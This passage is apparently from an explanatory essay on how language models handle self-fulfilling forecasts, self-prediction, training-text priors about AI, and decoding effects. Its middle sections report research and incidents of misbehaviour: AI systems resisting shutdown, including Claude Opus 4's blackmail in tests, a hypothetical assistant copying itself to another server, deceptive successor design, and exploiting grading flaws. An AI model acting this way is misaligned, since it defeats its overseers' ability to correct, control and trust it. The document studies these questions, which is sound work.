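Before conditioning, the two stories that end in a crash have a total probability of 0.41, the same figure the model reached by assuming a typical forecast. Conditioning on the call coming true removes the stories in which it was wrong, and "no crash" remains about twice as likely as "crash". A forecaster choosing between 0.9 and 0.2 by expected score would choose 0.9. Conditioning also favours the more certain forecast, but only enough to raise the weight of 0.9 from 30% to 33%. It would make "crash" the more likely call only if the prior weight on 0.2 were below 9/17, or about 53%.

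The result depends on what it means for a forecaster to be right. If it means only that the published probability is calibrated, both 0.2 and 0.9 qualify and the weights stay at 70% and 30%. Bengio and colleagues would apply this consistency condition to published predictions. It removes forecasts that are not fixed points and keeps the relative weights of the rest. For example, if the prior gave 50% to 0.2, 30% to 0.5 and 20% to 0.9, removing 0.5 would leave 71% on 0.2 and 29% on 0.9.

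A reputation for never being wrong is a much stronger condition. If the forecaster in the story publishes the same figure for several separate markets, all of which react as in the crash example, and every headline call comes true, then each correct call multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 9/8. If the odds start at 70/30 in favour of 0.2, then 0.2 is still slightly ahead after seven correct calls, but 0.9 is ahead after eight. So a model that believed in infallible predictors could favour the same forecast as a score maximiser without aiming for accuracy. The choice would still depend on the prior, through the model's beliefs about predictors, which depend on the training text.

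In ordinary generation, the prompt largely determines whether this conditioning happens. A prompt such as "The forecast that correctly called last year's market put the chance of a crash at" establishes that the forecast was correct before the model writes the figure. If the prompt only introduces a forecast, the model writes "20%" with its usual probability of 0.7. A prior that favors reliable forecasters then makes the market more likely to do what the forecast suggested in the rest of the article.

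Selection works differently when a program searches among finished or partial texts. One example, from the 2019 post, is beam search, which extends many partial texts in parallel and drops the least probable. If false forecasts make a story improbable, the search tends to drop those texts once the outcome becomes clear, leaving mostly self-fulfilling forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that a model might itself learn to search over its predictions and choose among them by expected score instead of by the prior.

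### What current models do

No published experiment appears to show which of these calculations, if any, a language model performs when its own forecast will affect the outcome. To tell them apart, an experimenter could describe the market's reactions in the prompt, include a record of past forecasts, and gradually raise the share of 0.9 forecasts in that record from 50% to 65%. A model that assumed a typical forecast would raise its answer smoothly from 0.55 to about 0.66. A model that applied f many times, starting from the average, would jump from about 0.2 to about 0.9 once the share passed 57%. A model that weighed stories by whether the forecast came true would also change its answers with the prompt's description of the forecaster's track record.

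The closest existing work uses games in which each player must anticipate the others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) explains the usual scale for how many steps ahead a player reasons. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. In a common version of the "beauty contest", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. This is the same repeated calculation as in the crash example, but the beauty contest has only one fixed point, at zero. The assumption about level-0 players therefore affects the pick at any given level, but the picks approach zero as the level rises whatever that assumption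 is.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses games in which different depths of reasoning lead to different actions, and estimates the depth of four language models on a scale up to ten. It also checks whether the models' written reasoning has the same depth as their actions. In the crash example, ten steps would take a model from 0.5 to within 0.001 of the fixed point. But a model that chooses a suitable action might only be extending a pattern from previous rounds, rather than reasoning its way there. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points out that several earlier studies looked for strategic behaviour without isolating the mechanism behind it. The paper proposes varying how strongly the players' outcomes depend on one another, which for a forecast would mean varying the slope of f.

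### Whether models can predict themselves

There is more evidence about the assumption a model would make concerning its own output. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models from six companies how they would behave in nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then correlated the predictions with the models' measured behaviour:

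| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. But on tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards them for tracking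 their own behaviour.

If forecasting is similar, a model asked to take its own forecast into account would rely on a somewhat flattering prior about AI systems in general. However, the tests did not involve forecasts and the models were chatbots, so this is indirect evidence about base models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older experiment by Laine and colleagues that is closer to the choice between 0.2 and 0.9. Two decision rules applied equally well to a situation, and each model had to predict which one it would use. Every model they tested did only marginally better than chance.

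Some evidence points the other way. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict features of their own responses without writing out any reasoning. In one task, the model had to name a particular one of the first ten words it would write in response to a prompt. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues also trained a small model to begin its responses to certain prompts with arbitrary words. It became better at saying what its first word would be, although its training never included that question.

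These findings may be compatible, because Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about the response to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is that the network represents a feature of a single response while computing that response, but no single computation represents its overall rate of doing something. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) supports the first half of this explanation. Ashok and May trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, on a model's internal representation of a prompt. The probes could often predict how the model would behave over its whole response before it had generated a word, though they did worse on longer responses. This doesn't show that the model itself uses the information, but a model answering "What is the chance of a crash?" might have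 some access to the figure it is about to give. When it predicts a world in which AI systems will publish many forecasts next year, it would have to rely on a general picture of how such systems behave.

Training can improve self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers showed models their own responses to prompts that contained a hint and asked whether the answer would change without it. Models trained on the results of such experiments became substantially better at answering this question. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, later researchers attributed this advantage to similarity, since a model is better at predicting models similar to it and is most similar to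 itself.

Blandfort and Pawar also encountered a fixed-point problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their self-descriptions partly described the models as they were before training. Measuring the new behaviour and training on it would change the behaviour again, so a model would describe itself correctly only if training on its own description left its behaviour unchanged. The improvement in self-prediction also didn't generalize broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

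## What the training text says about predictors and AI systems

A language model that runs an AI assistant produces the assistant's side of a conversation by predicting it. If the model predicts that the assistant will refuse a request, it writes a refusal, which immediately makes the prediction true. The crash forecast, by contrast, could come true only through investors' reactions.

Suppose an assistant reads an email saying that its operators will shut it down tonight, and let p be the probability the model gives to the assistant trying to stop them. The assistant's reply is sampled from the model's distribution, so the assistant tries to stop them with probability p. The response function is therefore f(p) = p, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Applying f repeatedly leaves any starting guess unchanged, whereas in the crash example it moved most guesses to 0.2 or 0.9. The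 expected log score, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a score maximiser would have reason to be certain but not to prefer either answer. Whether the assistant accepts the shutdown therefore depends on what the model has learned about AI systems.

### From the prompt to the kind of AI

On the simulator view, a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" makes it likely that an AI system wrote the replies. The model infers what kind of AI system from descriptions of such systems in the novels, news reports and research papers it was trained on, then writes what that kind of system would write. Each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it is also evidence about what kind of system is writing.

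Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt leaves a 70% chance that the author is a loyal AI, which resists a shutdown 5% of the time, and a 30% chance that it is a self-preserving AI, which resists 80% of the time. The model gives resistance a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275. Its reply then becomes evidence for whichever kind of author was more likely to write it. If the model happens to write a reply in which the assistant copies itself to another server, the chance that the author is self-preserving rises from 30% to 87%, and the probability of resisting at the next opportunity rises to 0.70. If the assistant accepts the shutdown instead, that probability falls to 0.11.

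The model needs only a general picture of AI systems for any of this, not a concept of itself. Blandfort and Pawar think models learn that picture from text.

In March 2025, the researcher Alex Turner described the harmful version of this process in the essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that descriptions of misaligned AI systems in the training text make models trained on it less aligned. If that is true, descriptions of well-behaved systems should make models more aligned.

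### Changing what the text says

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions by training models from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called *midtraining*.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned one would be useful to an AI with almost any goal of its own. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it appear to follow the specification while being loyal to the AI's own values. The prompt begins with a statement that the reader is an AI, and the model answers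 with a letter. They averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options in reverse order.

For each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction passages, and most explained why the AI rejected the alternative. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so they could check whether any effect carried over to new situations.

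The aligned documents made up about 1% of one model's training text, and the misaligned documents made up about 1% of another's. A third model was trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. Other models received the documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were new documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, and its last column gives the share after post-training with no system prompt.

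| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned documents at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
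| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned documents at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Random guessing would give the misaligned answer half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% shows little preference either way. The rise to 51% with misaligned documents throughout training is weak evidence that misaligned examples make a model misaligned. The results for late documents are better evidence, since 67% and 74% are well above chance and the effect extended to the textbook questions. The fall from 45% to 9% is the clearest result for documents present throughout training, and it extended to those questions too.

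Post-training used about two million example conversations, then pairs of replies in which one was preferable. It narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout also gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. If so, a description can have the opposite effect on a finished chatbot from the one it has on a base model.

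The researchers then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice and programming examples, and the misalignment rates mostly stayed at their post-training levels. But a little training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, which was already known to damage models, made all four of the main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents.

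The experiment's main weakness is that the documents closely resemble the test. The textbook questions reduce this problem, but the same model wrote them in the same format. Each condition also had only one training run, and choosing between two letters is much easier than acting well over a long task.

### Whether the effect reaches deployed systems

In 2025, the AI Futures Project argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minor influence on a finished model's values. It pointed out that Claude 4 behaves like the assistant its developers trained, although the training text is full of hostile robots. It also discussed an earlier study in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often exploits flaws in how its tasks are graded. Claude then exploited such flaws more often, but most kinds of post-training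 nearly eliminated the difference.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a model similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, another on as many misaligned ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests of the model acting as an agent, such as programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

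OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that later training improves its behaviour faster. That would explain why even the misaligned documents sometimes helped, which is evidence against the simple account of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns whatever conduct the text describes. However, OpenAI tried only one kind of document, added late and in a fairly small amount, so its result does not rule out an effect from other text.

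Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models after Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and concerned with self-preservation, and that its post-training at the time made this neither better nor worse. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers considered science fiction the most likely source. Anthropic offered this explanation after observing the behaviour. A direct test would compare Claude with a copy trained without those stories, as Tice and colleagues did with their much smaller models.

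Anthropic's remedy does provide some evidence that text can affect behaviour in realistic tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that documents about Claude's constitution, the written principles it should follow, improved its behaviour as an agent in situations outside the training examples. The improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning. Documents that explain principles may therefore carry over to new tasks better than OpenAI's fictional scenarios did. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also reports better adherence to a constitution when text about the desired character was included from the start of pretraining, though its test used multiple-choice questions based on the same constitution.

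Baines and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing how a model chooses between equally consistent answers. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on text about clerks who minimise cost. Both models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When later cases had the charter favouring a more expensive crew, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with both motives, so this difference came from the earlier text.

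They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted what each model had read. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Examples that fit both motives equally well don't change the odds between them, however many there are. But if each of the 164 others were only 10% more likely under one motive than under the other, they would multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. A prior can decide between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, but it has little influence once even a small part of the evidence favours one of them.

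The first model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, even though it now usually chose the cheapest crew. So a model can describe its motives in terms drawn from one set of documents while acting in line with another. In a further test, fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed clerks applying those two rules with general descriptions of clerks who followed them.

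### Frequency in the corpus and the inferred source

The AI Futures Project also argued that one more story about AI is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else a model reads. One story is a tiny share of the corpus, but the formula from Xie and colleagues weights each possible source by its probability given the prompt, which can be very different from its share of the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages in which an AI learns that its owners will replace it. Of these, 900 come from novels, where the AI resists 80% of the time, and 100 come from technical reports, where it resists 10% of the time. Overall, it resists in 73% of the passages. Now suppose a prompt has the layout of a company's system log, which is 36 times as common in reports as in novels. The odds that the passage comes from a novel rather than a report become 900 × 1 to 100 × 36, or 1 to 4, and the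 probability that the AI resists is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

The same amount of new text can therefore have different effects depending on its genre. If the developers add 100 novels in which the AI accepts its replacement, the probability falls only from 0.24 to about 0.235. If they add 100 reports in which it does so, the probability falls to 0.13, because reports become more common and a smaller share of them describe resistance.

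The results from Tice and colleagues fit this pattern. Their keyword list flagged 9.3% of the ordinary pretraining text as possibly about AI, about nine times the share of the aligned documents they added, yet adding those documents reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. They also tried adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful AI companion. The stories reduced misalignment much less than the scenario documents did, even though they contained more tokens (about 880 million, compared with about 500 million). A model answering a question about a high-stakes decision may not treat a novel about a raft journey as a likely source. Tice and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that most of a novel is about plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to generalize from the stories.

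They also checked their questions on GPT-5.2, a finished chatbot. It gave the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when the prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when it was asked what a misaligned AI would choose. GPT-5.2 was following an instruction, so this doesn't measure a base model's prior. But the training text was the same in both cases, so its overall frequencies could not have determined the answer.

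The order of the text also matters. Spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents through training reduced misaligned answers to 9%, while placing half a billion tokens at the end reduced them to 1%. If only the amount of text mattered, the larger amount would have had more influence. Xie and colleagues assume that a network fits its whole training distribution exactly, which a network that weights recent text more heavily doesn't do.

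### What the text might favour in a forecast

These experiments are about how AI systems behave, and none of them tested forecasts of outside events such as a market crash. The claims about forecasts below are conjecture, and all the numbers in them are invented.

Newspapers report dramatic events more often than ordinary ones. Suppose that one year in ten brings a crash, and that a crash year produces nine times as many articles about the market's year as a calm one. Half of all such articles then describe a crash. A model that matches those frequencies when prompted for next year's news will write a crash article half the time. If readers were as credulous as in the earlier example, crashes would occur with frequency 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.525. If the model wrote crash articles only one time in ten, the frequency would be 0.185. As in that example, the share of articles that come true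 would hardly differ between the two cases.

This bias should affect a stated probability less directly. A sentence beginning "The probability of a crash is" usually comes from someone making or reporting an estimate, and how often newspapers write about crashes has little bearing on which figure comes next. A bias could remain if journalists prefer to quote the economist who says "90%", since that figure would then appear in more articles than its number of supporters would suggest. A prompt that clearly identifies the source as a central bank's report should reduce the effect.

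The text may also misrepresent how often forecasts come true. Suppose that analysts predict a crash 100 times and are right 10 times, and that later writers mention each success 20 times and each failure once. Then 200 of the 290 later mentions, or 69%, describe a correct forecast, although only 10% of the forecasts were correct. A model trained on these mentions would tend to continue a story about a crash forecast with a crash. The bias could equally run the other way, because people also enjoy writing about experts who were badly wrong. Researchers could measure the bias by collecting forecasts as they are published and counting how often later text mentions each one.

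Fiction seems to lean more clearly towards dramatic predictions that come true. An author usually includes a prophecy because it will matter to the plot, and it often comes true because people try to prevent it, as in the story of Oedipus. A novel would rarely include a forecast that gives a crash a 20% chance and is followed by a calm year. This matters for prompts that try to get better forecasts by describing the forecaster as a superintelligent machine that has never been wrong. Few real forecasters fit that description and many fictional ones do, so the prompt may make the model treat the text as more likely to come from a novelist and less likely to come from an economist. Its forecast may then shift from a 20% chance of a crash towards catastrophe.

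## Sampling: how one continuation is drawn and then treated as evidence

Karan and Du point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) that a program that draws one token at a time from a base model produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model gives it. If the model, given a prompt, assigns a probability of 0.7 to "20%" and 0.3 to "90%", the program prints "90%" in about three runs out of ten, because it doesn't search for the most probable forecast. The pretraining prior determines how probable each self-consistent forecast is, and a random draw selects the one readers see.

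*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same thing in the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start and keeps it in mind, but a chatbot doesn't commit to one. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that response, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

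Developers often change the next-token probabilities before drawing from them. One way is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the *temperature*, and rescale the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable. In *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most probable token.

Suppose a prompt asks for next year's market news, and the model gives the headline "Calm" a probability of 0.55 and "Crash" 0.45. Articles about calm years vary, so "Calm" leads to five continuations with a probability of 0.2 each. Articles about crashes are similar, so "Crash" leads to one continuation with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1. The most likely calm article has a total probability of 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, and the most likely crash article has 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Greedy decoding starts with "Calm", so it never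 produces the most likely article. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the headline probabilities to 0.3025 and 0.2025, then rescales them to about 0.60 and 0.40.

A program could instead sharpen the probabilities of whole texts, for example by squaring the probability of every complete article and rescaling. The table compares the methods. Its last column assumes the credulous readers from the earlier example, where a crash follows 95% of crash articles and 10% of calm ones.

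| Method | Chance of a crash article | Chance of the likeliest text | Frequency of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.48 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.396 | 0.44 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Squaring whole texts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest text slightly less likely, even though it favours probable tokens. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains why in a short proof. Temperature sampling rescales the probabilities after every token, by a factor that depends on the text so far. After "Calm", the five squared probabilities add up to only 0.2, so rescaling multiplies each of them by five, whereas after "Crash" they add up to 0.82 and rescaling changes little. "Calm" is therefore not penalised for leading only to improbable articles. Karan and Du write that low temperature favours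 tokens with "several but low likelihood completions".

No program can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate whole-text sharpening. Their program cuts a text at a random point, generates a new ending, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. With enough repetitions, base models nearly matched models trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on mathematics problems, and sometimes beat them on other tasks. So in mathematics, the texts to which a base model assigns the highest probability tend to be correct. In the market example, the crash article is the most probable text only because crash reports resemble one another. A developer who chose a decoding method for its results in mathematics could unintentionally change how often generated articles report a crash.

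### Evidence from a token nobody chose

Once the program has drawn "90%", that figure becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. In the training text, people wrote such figures, often for reasons the text does not give, so a figure was evidence about what its writer knew. The model makes the same inference from "90%", even though the program drew it at random.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses the resulting error, known as an *auto-suggestive delusion*. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model now acts in the expert's place,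 it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

The model has *conditioned* on its action, meaning that it treated the choice of box as an observation and updated its beliefs about whatever led to it. It should have treated the choice as an *intervention*, something set from outside, which is evidence only about its effects. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next, the two calculations are

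P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an informed expert would take this action. Pretraining teaches a model to include that factor, because every earlier token in a training document came from its author.

Ortega and colleagues show how persistent the error can be with a model that repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds favoring machine 3 over any particular rival by three. But an expert would be six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it were the best, so a model that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies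 those odds by six, and they double despite the loss. In two of three simulated runs of twenty rounds, a model that conditioned on its choices settled on a wrong machine. A model that treated them as interventions ended up mostly on the best machine in all three.

The same confusion affects what a model can learn about self-fulfilling forecasts. Imagine a market in which readers ignore forecasts and the chance of a crash depends only on banks' confidential loan figures. The figures are bad in 30% of years. A crash follows in 90% of those years and in 20% of the others. Economists who have seen the figures write "90%" in bad years and "20%" in the rest. In the training text, crashes therefore follow "90%" nine times out of ten and "20%" two times out of ten, as they would if both forecasts were self-fulfilling. But if a model that hasn't seen the figures draws "90%", the draw doesn't change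 them, and the probability of a crash given what the model knows is still 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Without the figures, 0.41 is the only self-consistent forecast, although 0.2 and 0.9 look self-consistent in the training text.

In this notation, the response function f(p) is P(crash | do(publish p)). Text records how often crashes followed when forecasters chose to publish p, but that frequency also reflects what the forecasters knew. A model that learned f from such records would overestimate how much forecasts affect the chance of a crash wherever forecasters were well informed.

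Conditioning on drawn tokens can be appropriate, because it gives each complete text its correct probability and keeps texts coherent. If the model ignored what "90%" implies about the loan figures, it would go on to describe healthy banks 70% of the time. Its inference about those figures can still be false, because the banks exist outside the text. In twenty questions, however, the chatbot can't be wrong about its object, because there is no object apart from the conversation. The same is true of the assistant in the earlier example whose first act of resistance made further resistance more likely, because the model's inference about the character helps create the character.

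Ortega and colleagues expect the two calculations to differ little when the text from outside already reveals most of the hidden fact, so including the loan figures in the prompt would largely prevent the error. They also propose a training method, *counterfactual teaching*, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what the right action would have been. The expert must be able to respond to situations the model creates. Recorded text can't replace the expert, because when the model's action differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such records alone as an open problem.

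### Self-conditioning in recent models

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in current language models. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. With a flawless history, the largest models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that the models are continuing the text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

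This inference is about the author's competence rather than a hidden fact in the world, and past errors can be good evidence of how competent an author is. It becomes a delusion when a few unlucky draws lead a capable model to write like an incompetent one. The effect may also depend on how hard each step is. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter accurately when each turn required only adding one.

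Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have worked out each turn from scratch because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the text. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason in writing, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

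Ordinary conversations show a similar persistence. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available chatbots series of related questions. On one set of requests, the chatbots refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. False answers were less persistent. On one set of factual questions, 74% of answers were false after a false answer and 62% after a true one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely the same pattern. The conversation history may account for only part of the difference, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other, and similar questions tend to get similar answers anyway. The effect shrank when they shuffled the questions, as either explanation would predict.

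A single sentence can be enough to influence an agent's choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's written reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The more confident the agent already was in a move, the less the sentence influenced its choice (a rank correlation of −0.42). This fits the Bayesian account, in which the same evidence changes a probability less when that probability is already close to one.

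To treat its own words as interventions, a model would have to distinguish its own words from words inserted by others. Some models can partly do this. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers put the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when they also altered its earlier internal activity to represent bread. So these models, especially Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, check a reply against what they were computing before it. This check wouldn't help with a forecast drawn at random, because the model did produce "90%". It could correctly recognise the figure as its own and still treat it as evidence about the banks.

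*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examined how fully trained chatbots respond to users' delusional beliefs in long conversations. Some treated the earlier dialogue as an established view of the world, while safer models evaluated it as evidence and acknowledged their own earlier mistakes. Chatbots can therefore correct what they have already written, though the comparison doesn't show which part of their training produced this ability.

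### Predictor-policy incoherence

A model can also mispredict its own later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) calls this *predictor-policy incoherence*. It arises when somebody asks a model to imitate a successful agent, for example by stating at the start of the text that the agent won. An early action is then evidence about which kind of agent is playing, and most agents in the training data may be poor. The model avoids plans that need several good moves in a row, as if the later moves would be played badly.

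Their example is a game of three rounds in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart has a one-half chance of winning, whatever follows. Any other sequence loses. Suppose a model is trained on games by players who choose at random. Players who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time and those who start with a heart win half the time, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore also starts with a heart two thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it chooses two more and always wins, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. The model plays badly even though it predicts its training data perfectly, so a larger model or more of the same data would not help.

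Formally, let π(a | s) be the probability that a player takes action a in situation s, and let G(π) be the same player's behaviour restricted to games that it wins. The incoherence of π is

κ(π) = Σ_s KL(G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s))

This is zero when learning that the player will win changes nothing about what it is likely to do. Douglas and colleagues prove that if a model repeatedly retrains on its own games and imitates the winners among them, its behaviour approaches an optimal policy and κ approaches zero, provided that every action had some probability at the start. In the card game, the process runs as follows:

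| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Model imitating winners | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After retraining once | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After retraining twice | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| After retraining three times | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Retraining works because the new records show how the model itself plays after a diamond, but they must also identify the winner correctly. Ortega and colleagues warn that without such feedback, retraining a model on its own text only confirms its delusions.

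Even unlimited retraining does not eliminate the prior. The proof shows that equally good actions keep the original ratio of their weights. In the crash example, a model that retrained on its calibrated forecasts would therefore keep its original weights on 0.2 and 0.9. If it retrained on headline calls that came true, 0.9 would eventually dominate, as it did in the stories about a forecaster who is never wrong.

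Douglas and colleagues tested both problems on small networks. In one test, a network learned to open a padlock with fifteen switches from records of experts who knew the code. Ten digits of the code never changed, and the other five were different in every game. The network flipped the last switches more or less at random and then predicted that the lock would open. Fine-tuning on its own attempts, with the failures correctly labelled, reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The network opened the lock only slightly more often (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), so it had mainly learned to stop predicting success.

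The other test used noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. Two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a network imitating winners from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But the gap between its behaviour with and without the instruction to win fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees greater coherence only in the limit, but it makes the better play weak evidence that the network had become more coherent.

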